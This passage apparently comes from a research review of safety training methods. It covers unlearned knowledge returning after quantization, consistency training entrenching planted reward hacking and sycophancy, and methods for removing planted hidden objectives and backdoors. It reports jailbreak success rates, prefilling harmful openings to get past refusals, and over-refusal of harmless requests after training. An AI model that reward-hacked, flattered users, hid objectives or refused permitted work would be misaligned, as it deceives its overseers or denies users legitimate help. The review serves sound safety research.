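| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary loss | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

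Across both datasets, models trained with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose when run at full precision, and 83% when rounded to 4 bits. At 8 bits, they behaved much as they did at full precision. The knowledge returned just as readily under two more careful rounding methods, which use sample text to limit the errors. In several cases, rounding also repaired damage from unlearning. After gradient ascent with KL, for example, it raised the retained score from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the score of the rounded original model.

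The size of the recovery depends on whether it is measured against the original model before or after rounding. For the news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 13% before rounding and 54% after. These figures match the verbatim scores divided by the unrounded original's score. But rounding also weakens the original's memory, and dividing by the rounded original's score raises the 54% to 92%.

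The bucket argument is also incomplete. If weights are spread evenly across buckets 0.1 wide, a change of 0.007 moves 7% of them into the next bucket, and each of those changes by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.007, but it is concentrated in 7% of the weights. Rounding therefore does not simply erase the update, which leaves unexplained why the forgetting does not survive in this coarser form.

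Wang and colleagues found that small random changes to an unlearned model's weights affect the forget loss much more than the retain loss. Their explanation is that the forgetting depends on a precise combination of weights, which rounding disturbs.

### The retain term and the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of removed knowledge to two common practices, using a retain term and using a small learning rate. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. It is typically 0.00001 or less in unlearning, whereas it peaked at 0.0003 in the main training of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model. Both practices keep the new weights near the old ones, but their effects can be partly separated using the experiments.

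Small unlearning steps can be enough for removed knowledge to return, even without a retain term. When Zhang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent on a benchmark about famous people, the score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 85.9 to 46.1, then rose to 64.6 when the model was quantized to 4 bits.

With the learning rate fixed, adding a retain term makes recovery much larger. At 4 bits, NPO's verbatim score was 7.0 without a retain term and at least 66.0 with either one. But NPO alone had also erased the model's knowledge of the fan wiki, so its low score partly reflects damage to the model. The same is true of gradient ascent alone, which scored zero on everything.

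However, removed knowledge does not always return when unlearning uses a retain term. In a method called SURE, Zhang and colleagues kept NPO's ordinary retain loss at the same weight of 300, but raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the 1% of the model's modules with the largest gradients on the forget loss. The verbatim score at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to zero. This result doesn't show the effect of the learning rate alone, because SURE also limits which modules are updated. When they raised the rate and updated every module, the model lost nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to retain in three of the four combinations, but they report that test only at full precision.

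Recovery most likely depends on how far and in what way the weights move. Small steps limit the movement directly, and a retain term limits it by opposing changes that would disturb the model's behavior on the retain data. An experiment that varied step size and the retain term independently, with every module trainable, would show how much each contributes.

### Making forgetting survive compression

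SURE stops verbatim recall from returning but does not always remove the underlying knowledge. With NPO and KL, SURE lowered the verbatim score at 4 bits from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score on questions about the novels was 36.9, almost the same as the 36.8 of the original model rounded to 4 bits. With gradient ascent and the ordinary retain loss, SURE reduced the model's scores on separate tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge to almost zero.

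Wang and colleagues look for a flatter region, where small changes to the weights matter less. They find the weights that the forget loss is much more sensitive to than the retain loss is, and compute the forget loss with the rows containing those weights rounded. This form of *quantization-aware training* makes the model forget with rounding already in place. They also update only the layers that matter more for forgetting than for retaining. The next table shows 4-bit scores on the news articles, where lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the third.

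| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never trained on the forget articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| The same with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
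| The same with Wang and colleagues' method | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both remedies bring forgetting close to the level of a model that never saw the articles. Wang and colleagues' method preserves more of the knowledge meant to be kept than SURE does, but still leaves the model 8 to 9 points short.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights, train a low-rank change to them, and add that change before rounding. Training the change this way tolerates a learning rate of 0.0001 or more, so the update can be large enough to move weights across the edges of rounding buckets. The clearest gain was on the novels, with gradient ascent and KL. At 4 bits, the score on forget questions fell from 23.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to zero with the low-rank change, and the retained score rose from 44.1 to 50.3. For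 NPO with the ordinary retain loss, the retained score rose from 50.2 to 58.1.

Results elsewhere were weaker. With NPO and KL, the low-rank change lowered the retained score on the novels from 48.5 to 42.0. On the news articles, gradient ascent with KL left a verbatim score of 41.7 at 4 bits, not far below the original's 46.4. With SHRED, low-rank training lowered general ability by about 8 points.

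Abitante and colleagues set out to stop rounding from restoring removed knowledge, but in their own baselines with ordinary fine-tuning and a retain term, rounding did not restore knowledge of the novels. With gradient ascent and either retain loss, the verbatim score was zero at both precisions, and scores on forget questions fell at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues saw knowledge return on the same benchmark with the same four combinations of unlearning method and retain loss, so recovery must depend on details of training that neither paper isolates.

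Unlearning with *RA²* also survived quantization to 4 bits, despite the method's strong retain term. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions moved only from 29.3% to 29.0%, and on cybersecurity questions from 27.3% to 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for RMU on the novels, where the verbatim score rose from 14.2 to 50.5. The two tests are not equivalent, since a model can fail multiple-choice questions and still continue a memorized passage.

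## When does training a model on its own answers entrench a flaw?

Consistency training uses a model's earlier behavior as the target for a change, whereas unlearning uses it to decide what to preserve. Many models answer a plain question well but go wrong when the prompt also contains something misleading, so the developer trains the model to answer the misleading version as it already answers the plain one. This requires no human-written answers, but it also copies any flaws in the model's answers to the plain questions.

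### Copying the response to a clean prompt

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) studies two failures of this kind. Sycophancy is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A jailbreak is text, such as a role-playing scenario, that gets a model to fulfill a request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the *clean prompt* is the plain request, and the *wrapped prompt* is the same request with the misleading text added.

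Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt as it gave to the clean one. In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the model answers 4. The wrapped prompt adds that a math expert usually answers 5, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to still answer 4. The model writes all the target answers before this training starts, so the reference is the earlier model's behavior on the clean prompts.

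*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced BCT and covered nine kinds of biased reasoning. Training against one also reduced the other eight, without any labels for correct answers. But to target a particular bias, a developer needs a prompt that doesn't trigger it, which isn't always possible. For example, some models favor answers in certain positions, and multiple-choice options have to appear in some order.

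The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), records the original model's internal activations at every layer as it reads the clean prompt. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between those activations and the ones the wrapped prompt produces. It compares only the text that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable. Irpan and colleagues had run an experiment without training that suggested the idea could work. When they copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the wrapped prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

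The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on plain questions also rose slightly.

### Fresh answers and stale ones

A developer could instead train on a fixed set of good answers, but Irpan and colleagues argue that these go stale in two ways. *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes the rules, such as how blunt a refusal should be, but the answers still follow the old ones. *Capability staleness* occurs when the answers come from a weaker model. Self-written answers avoid the first problem as long as the model already follows the new rules on clean prompts.

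The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. In the sycophancy tests, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. In the jailbreak tests, the stale answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two right-hand columns show results on harmless requests that look harmful.

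| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Training on stale answers, which came from the older model, caused fewer of these refusals. On Gemma 3 27B it caused more, and the model answered 69.9% of the harmless requests, compared with 89.4% after BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, jailbreaks succeeded only 3.9% of the time after training on stale answers, compared with 33.7% after BCT. MMLU accuracy was slightly lower with stale answers on all three models. Training on answers from one generation back therefore seems to do little harm,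 and sometimes works better than training on the model's own answers.

It is also uncertain how much BCT increases refusals of harmless requests. The two tests of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and some other BCT settings produced fewer refusals but a smaller safety gain. Irpan and colleagues also did not use the usual remedy of adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers.

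### What the filter contributed

For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Every BCT target was therefore a refusal, which made the targets safe but probably also explains some of the unnecessary refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw a similar effect when most of their replay examples were refusals.

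The filter also relied on a standard from outside the model, because people had to decide which requests the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train for self-consistency much more widely, for example so that a model that learns a new fact also rejects statements that contradict it. Their objective scores how a model's answers relate to each other, which doesn't require knowing whether any are right. A model that chose option A on every multiple-choice question would be perfectly consistent across rewordings. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training can settle on useless solutions, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness,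 or limiting drift from the original policy, though limiting drift does not help if the original policy has the flaw.

### Starting from a flawed model

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model is flawed from the start. They made 108 *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known flaw, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. There were four flaws:

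- *Reward hacking.* For example, the model writes code that works only on the test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment.* This came from training on risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy.* The model saw about 20 math problems in which it confirmed a user's correct answer, and then confirmed wrong answers too.
- *Spurious correlation.* The model gives restaurant reviews a higher rating if they mention ambiance.

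They then applied ACT, BCT and five methods that train the model on its own answers to new prompts. The first keeps whichever of three answers the model is most confident in. The second generates three answers with different sampling procedures and uses a small ranking model to choose one. The third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. The fourth has the model revise its own draft, and the fifth has it grade its answer and puts the grade before the answer.

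The next table shows the average change in how often the flaw appeared after ACT and BCT, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which it became less common. Each average covers 20 runs.

| Flaw | ACT | Runs improved | BCT | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
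| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

ACT removed most of the reward hacking but made sycophancy much more common. Some of the improvement may come from damage to the models, since a model that has lost most of its abilities may also be unable to cheat. Average MMLU accuracy was 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. But the capability figures don't establish whether damage explains any of the improvement, because a breakdown of the same number of runs by starting model implies an average of about 33% for those five methods, not 52%.

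The other five methods had smaller effects. Across all seven, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, spurious correlations in half, reward hacking in 63%, and emergent misalignment in 72%. There were 160 to 175 runs per flaw, but they reuse a handful of starting models and so are not fully independent, which makes these percentages less precise than they look. Harmful compliance, which nobody had planted, also rose in 489 of 494 runs, although the average score was still low, at 0.113.

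### Why the two papers disagree

The same two methods reduced sycophancy at Google DeepMind and increased it here. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Ordinary aligned models usually answer clean prompts without sycophancy, so training them to copy those answers reinforces good behavior. The model organisms were already sycophantic about 78% of the time on average, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and training reinforced the sycophancy.

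This explanation doesn't quite fit the paper's example. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14. A wrong answer to the clean prompt can't be sycophantic, because the user hasn't proposed an answer. ACT and BCT may instead have made the models so bad at arithmetic that they no longer detected users' mistakes.

The starting model did matter for the other five methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, they raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version, which had no chat training, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterward.

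A flawed model can also supply good targets if the flaw appears only in some contexts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Africa as a co-author, tested BCT on models that had learned harmful behavior with inoculation prompting. The targets were the answers these models gave without the system prompt used in that earlier training. In three models, BCT cut misaligned answers with the prompt to nearly zero, and it also helped when the prompt was paraphrased.

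Training on good targets can still have bad side effects. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. On a set of math puzzles, its average frustration fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay cooperative under pressure, even when users demanded dangerous instructions. Gautam and colleagues cite this as support for the entrenchment finding, but the increase in jailbreaks is better described as a side effect, because the calm answers did not contain the flaw that got worse.

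### Does choosing the best answer choose the flaw?

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and choosing from more answers can only maintain or increase that likelihood. If η never rises, the opposite holds. This is because the best of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, so if η rises with the score, its average over chosen answers rises too, and if η falls, the average falls.

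Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low score. Suppose also that 80% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic 60% of the time. The best-scoring of three random answers has a high score with probability 7/8, so it is sycophantic 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 75% of the time. If both groups were sycophantic 60% of the time, choosing the best-scoring answer would not change that rate.

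The experiments mostly resembled that last case. In most combinations of method and flaw, the misalignment rate varied by less than 10 points between score groups, so selection should have had little effect. Training still changed the models' behavior substantially.

Choosing from more answers did not have a consistent effect either. On a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B, the self-grading method cut hacking by 22% with one answer per prompt and by 0% with eight. Keeping the most confident answer cut it by 17% with one answer, 20% with four and 10% with sixteen. With one answer, there is nothing to choose from, so the test is good evidence that selection isn't necessary for an improvement. But it is too small to identify the best number of answers. The reported figures are consistent with a starting count of 41 hacks in 180 responses, so a 22% cut would be nine fewer hacks.

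### Training without selection

As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on one answer per prompt, generated by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. Reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points, a larger drop than three of the five answer-writing methods produced. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas four of the five methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. They conclude that training on self-written text is enough to suppress reward hacking, while scoring, selecting or revising the answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy.

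The conclusion about sycophancy is less secure. In direct comparisons with the control, only the method that checks agreement across formats raised sycophancy by a statistically significant amount. Most of the other methods also sample answers at random, so differences in sampling could explain part of the gap. In the main experiments, the self-grading method generated only one answer per prompt, so its 6.0-point rise cannot have come from choosing among candidates. Using an outside reward model to choose among the answers produced a similar pattern, with sycophancy falling in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

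It may seem odd that a model can change by learning to say what it already says. If it samples answers from its full distribution p and trains on all of them, the average first update is proportional to

Σ p(y) × ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Any systematic change must therefore come from a difference between the training answers and the model's usual output. Greedy decoding creates such a difference by favoring common choices over rare ones. Africa and Mani consider this kind of shift the main cause of their results, but they regard a complete causal account as an open problem.

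Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduces emergent misalignment if the least likely tokens are excluded from sampling. In one small experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then for ten rounds on its own answers sampled this way. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%. In a second test, the rate fell from 10.2% to 5.8% in a mildly affected model but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% in a model whose flaw the researchers had amplified fivefold.

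The proposed explanation is that sampling excluded bad continuations in the mild case because they were rare, but in the severe case they were common enough to enter the training data. When the models were asked for historical dinner guests, the probability of a dictator's name was 0.2% in the mild model and 1.6% in the severe one. Each test was a single run with 400 answers, so the rise to 19.0% could be due to chance.

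### Whose answers should the model learn from?

If the flawed model's own answers are the problem, answers from an unflawed model should be better. Africa and Mani tested this on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing some of the training answers with answers from either the original 8B model, which lacked the planted flaw, or the stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table shows the change in reward hacking relative to its starting rate, averaged over the five answer-writing methods.

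| Source of the new answers | None replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | −19.5% | −27.8% | −39.0% |
| 70B model | −24.9% | −11.7% | −2.4% |

The original model's answers doubled the improvement, while the stronger model's nearly eliminated it. With no answers replaced, the two rows should agree, so the gap of about 5 points between them is a rough estimate of the noise. The gap is much larger with half the answers replaced. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original model was the base or the instruction-tuned version, which matters because the two write quite differently.

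The original model's answers plausibly helped because that model had never learned to cheat in this way. The 70B model hadn't either, but its better answers were not a reliable substitute for the original model's, at least for this flaw in this one model. Africa and Mani suggest that the 70B model's answers may have been too unlike the small model's own, or too uniform.

### Brittle and coherent flaws

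Africa and Mani distinguish *brittle* flaws from *coherent* ones to explain why some flaws shrank and others grew. A brittle flaw varies from one answer to the next and easily disappears when the prompt or sampling changes, while a coherent flaw is a single strategy that works almost everywhere. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing test cases. Training for agreement should strengthen behavior that persists across prompts and samples, which would suppress brittle flaws and entrench coherent ones.

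The paper supports this by comparing 8B and 70B models' answers to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's flaw is when its prompt changes. The reward-hacking tasks were also more varied than the common-divisor problems used for sycophancy, which could produce a gap even if both flaws were equally coherent. Emergent misalignment is another difficulty because the paper introduces it as coherent misbehavior but later groups it with the brittle flaws that training suppressed.

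Model size may also affect whether a flaw is brittle. In the 70B models, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently. This is tentative because each setting used only one random seed, but a trial on a small model could make a method look safe for a large model when it isn't.

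To use this distinction to predict whether training will entrench a flaw, a developer would have to measure the flaw's coherence beforehand. They could vary the prompts and sampling as the planned training method would and count how often the flaw persists. This works only for flaws the developer already knows how to detect. Africa and Mani expect deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, to be coherent, but they did not test this.

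## Do hidden objectives survive clean-up that stays close to the flawed model?

Consistency training takes its targets from the flawed model. A developer who has found a flaw can instead supply correct answers, or a reward for them. But training still starts from the flawed model, and many methods also use that model as the reference to stay close to, so the behavior may barely change. The risk is greatest with a *hidden objective*, a tendency that ordinary tests don't show, because a failed clean-up can look the same as a successful one.

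### Safety training that changed only the first few tokens

Ordinary safety training provided early evidence that a model's visible behavior can change while most of what underlies it stays the same. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that the per-token KL divergence between them on harmful answers was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones.

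Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening was enough to prevent most harmful responses even in the base model, whose rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made each response start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and it changed the first few tokens most.

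Both stages of safety training help explain this. People who write SFT examples don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RL, once the model always opens with a refusal, it is no longer trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. Even with the KL penalty, the optimal model would be more likely to turn back after a harmful opening, as long as turning back earned a higher reward. Training falls short of that optimum because the samples don't include such openings.

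Qi and colleagues deepened the change by training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the model harder to attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

### Five clean-up methods and three planted objectives

In 2026, one group of researchers tested how well five common training methods remove a hidden objective. They planted it themselves, so they knew exactly what to look for. Each model learned to pick whichever multiple-choice answer a cue in the prompt pointed to, instead of working out the question. There were three kinds of cue, each planted in a separate copy of the model:

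- *Grader hack.* A snippet of Python, supposedly from the grading program, shows the "correct" answer.
- *Metadata hack.* The answer appears in XML-formatted data attached to the question.
- *Sycophancy.* An invented authority gives an opinion about the answer.

The researchers planted these objectives in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B by fine-tuning on 2,000 MMLU questions. The resulting models followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time and almost never mentioned it. The researchers then applied each clean-up method (SFT, DPO, self-distillation, and two RL algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO) and tested the models on 1,031 other questions. The table shows the drop in how often the models followed the cue, in percentage points. The figures for individual models are averages over the three objectives.

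| Method | Reported mean | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| Self-distillation | 16 | 3 | 35 | – |
| GRPO and PPO | 13 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| DPO | 9 | 1 | 1 | 24 |

DPO's mean drop of 9 points is misleading because most of it comes from one of the nine combinations of model and objective, the metadata hack in GPT-OSS-20B. There, DPO lowered the rate from 99% to 31%, but a further round of DPO on other questions raised it back to 90.5%. In the other eight combinations, the average drop was about 1 point.

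SFT seems to have returned the models to normal. In a control experiment, models followed the cue 26% to 34% of the time after SFT, compared with 33% to 44% for models that never had the objective. After DPO, models followed the cue 96% to 100% of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B is an odd case because it followed these cues 88.5% to 98% of the time before anyone planted anything. Going back to an earlier snapshot would not have helped, since it had nearly the same flaw.

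Keeping the model close to a flawed reference only partly explains why the weaker methods failed, and this explanation applies more to DPO than to RL.

### When every sample is the same bad answer

GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses with positive advantages become more likely. If every response follows the cue, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

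This happened in the failed RL runs, where the logged advantages were zero at every step. The researchers also drew eight answers from the flawed Qwen model for each of 30 prompts. None departed from the cue, even at a sampling temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common.

Results on Llama depended on the random seed. GRPO lowered the grader hack by 82 and 77 points with two seeds but did not lower it with a third. Sampling at a higher temperature helped in one case, where GRPO with eight samples at a temperature of 1.5 removed the metadata hack entirely, but with 16 samples it did not reduce the hack at all.

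The researchers suggest that a KL constraint may also have held RL back. It could have slowed a run that had begun to improve, but it can't explain the runs that never began to. At the start of training, the policy is identical to its reference, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. Without a signal from the reward, the model would not change, with or without the penalty. RL can also fail when there is no penalty. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with β, the penalty's weight, set to zero on a Qwen3-4B model that they had trained to follow similar cues. The model still followed them 74.8% of the time afterward, and its accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

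The paper comparing the five methods attributes self-distillation's failures to a weak signal from the teacher. If the teacher is the flawed model with a correct answer added to its prompt, it may still follow the cue, and then the student has nothing new to learn.

### How DPO can reach a low loss without fixing the answer

DPO's loss uses the flawed model as its reference. Training rewards the model for moving away from that reference, but when the reference assigns the bad answer a probability close to 1, the model can move far from it and still give the bad answer.

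Suppose the flawed model gives the good answer a probability of 0.000001 and the bad one nearly all the rest. After some training, the good answer has a probability of 0.001 and the bad one 0.999. The *margin*, which is the log-ratio for the good answer minus the log-ratio for the bad one, is

ln(0.001/0.000001) − ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 6.91 + 0.001 ≈ 6.9.

At β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start to −ln σ(6.9), or about 0.001, and updates have shrunk to 0.2% of their original size. The good answer is a thousand times as likely as before, but despite the low loss, the model still gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time. This is called *margin saturation*. The margin would have to reach 13.8 for the two answers to be equally likely.

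SFT doesn't stall this way, because its loss depends on the good answer's actual probability. At a probability of 0.001, the loss is still 6.9 and the update is nearly full size.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of a target margin that the reference sets. If the reference prefers the bad answer, the target is negative, so a policy that also prefers the bad answer can reach a low loss. As a remedy, the paper changes the loss so that the target can't be negative.

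Saturation does not explain all of the failures, however. With a smaller β, updates should shrink much later. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models a run that stops once the gradient with respect to the margin falls to a threshold τ, and finds that it stops at a margin of

(1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1).

With τ = 0.001, that value is 6.9 at β = 1 but about 46 at β = 0.1, well above the 13.8 needed for the good answer to become equally likely. Yet across 36 settings, with β from 0.01 to 1 and 2 to 10 passes through the data, DPO had no effect in 35 and lowered the rate by 0.6 points in the other.

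A likely second cause is that DPO trains on two supplied texts, and the model might not write either of them itself. If the rejected text is worded differently from the model's own cheating answers, training can make that text less likely without changing how likely those answers are. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the margin between the two texts and doesn't directly limit either one's probability. Even the preferred text can become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on 100 pairs of responses. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, but the margin grew because the rejected responses fell further, from −259 to −437.

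The logged loss in the DPO runs on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss can't be negative. Those runs must have logged or minimized some other quantity, so they are weaker evidence about DPO than the runs on the smaller models.

### How much credit does SFT deserve?

The test gave SFT very favorable conditions. The clean-up data repeated the 2,000 questions used to plant the objective, with the same cues but correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that a real developer may not know whether a model has a flaw, what caused it, or what triggers it. The planted objective also depended on short, easily recognized cues, unlike an aim that a model pursues over many steps.

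Planted flaws can also be so fragile that almost any training removes them. Another group of researchers tested this with *backdoors*, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They gave Llama-8B models 15 backdoors, such as insulting the user or mentioning cats in every response. They then fine-tuned the models to talk like a pirate, using ordinary requests without the trigger.

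When the bad behavior came only from a fixed system prompt, pirate training removed it without lowering math scores. Backdoors trained into all the model's weights lasted longer than those trained in with low-rank changes (LoRA), but pirate training still reduced the full-weight backdoors by about 25% on average before math performance fell by 10%. A Llama model that had memorized answers to MMLU questions kept most of them after pirate training, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase whatever a model learned last.

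The planted cheating looks similarly fragile. After DPO failed to remove it from the two smaller models, ordinary fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions lowered the average rate from 89% to 36%. In He and colleagues' failed GRPO run, unrelated reasoning examples lowered the rate from 74.8% to 5.2%. SFT's 83 points are therefore weak evidence that it would remove a more deeply ingrained flaw. The failures of DPO and RL are more informative, because these methods did not remove a flaw that was easy to remove.

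### Does the flaw come back?

He and colleagues also tested how long a clean-up lasts, and their results seem to contradict the case for SFT. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow misleading cues on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and cleaned it up with 1,000 new questions that had similar cues but correct answers. They then trained the cleaned models further, either on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the flaw or on up to 2,000 examples of the original cheating. The table shows how often a cue changed a correct answer to the wrong answer named in the cue. This rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the flaw was planted.

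| Clean-up method | After clean-up | After unrelated reasoning | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

He and colleagues' method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that draws on the idea of shallow alignment. It saves cheating responses from the flawed model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model in training continue them as well as answer the bare prompt. Only the continuation earns a reward. The model practices recovering from a bad start, and the samples in a group are less likely to be all alike. On Qwen3-4B, where plain GRPO had collapsed, PEARL cut the cheating rate to 1.6%. An SFT version that used the same cut-off responses was no more durable than ordinary SFT.

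The two studies differ most in the further training. The comparison of five methods used only harmless data, and cheating in SFT-cleaned models then fell from 47% to 33% on average. The rebound to 35.5% came from training on the cheating itself, which can teach the flaw again as well as revive what was left of it. He and colleagues' tests on a second flaw, emergent misalignment from insecure code, help separate these two effects. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, a model cleaned with SFT gave misaligned answers 14.8% of the time. An original model that had never been misaligned reached 26.5% after training on the same data, so much of the rise in the cleaned model may have been new learning.

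The two studies disagree little about harmless data. SFT-cleaned GPT-OSS-20B's rate of following cues rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, still well below the original model's 26.1%, and Qwen3-4B's barely changed, from 3.9% to 4.5%. The cleaned models in the other study started at 47%, so their rate had more room to fall. Ordinary fine-tuning may pull a model back toward its usual rate of following cues, whether it starts above or below that rate.

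The kind of flaw matters too. If a recognizable cue triggers the behavior, a developer can write correct answers to prompts containing that cue. On Qwen3-4B, the fix from SFT on such answers lasted better than PEARL's when the model was then trained on 2,000 cheating examples. Misalignment from insecure code has no such cue, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety examples. SFT on these lowered the misaligned share from 29.5% to 3.8%, and PEARL, after a short round of SFT, lowered it to 1.0%. After training on the 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the share with PEARL was only 1.7%. Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring this flaw back with any method tested.

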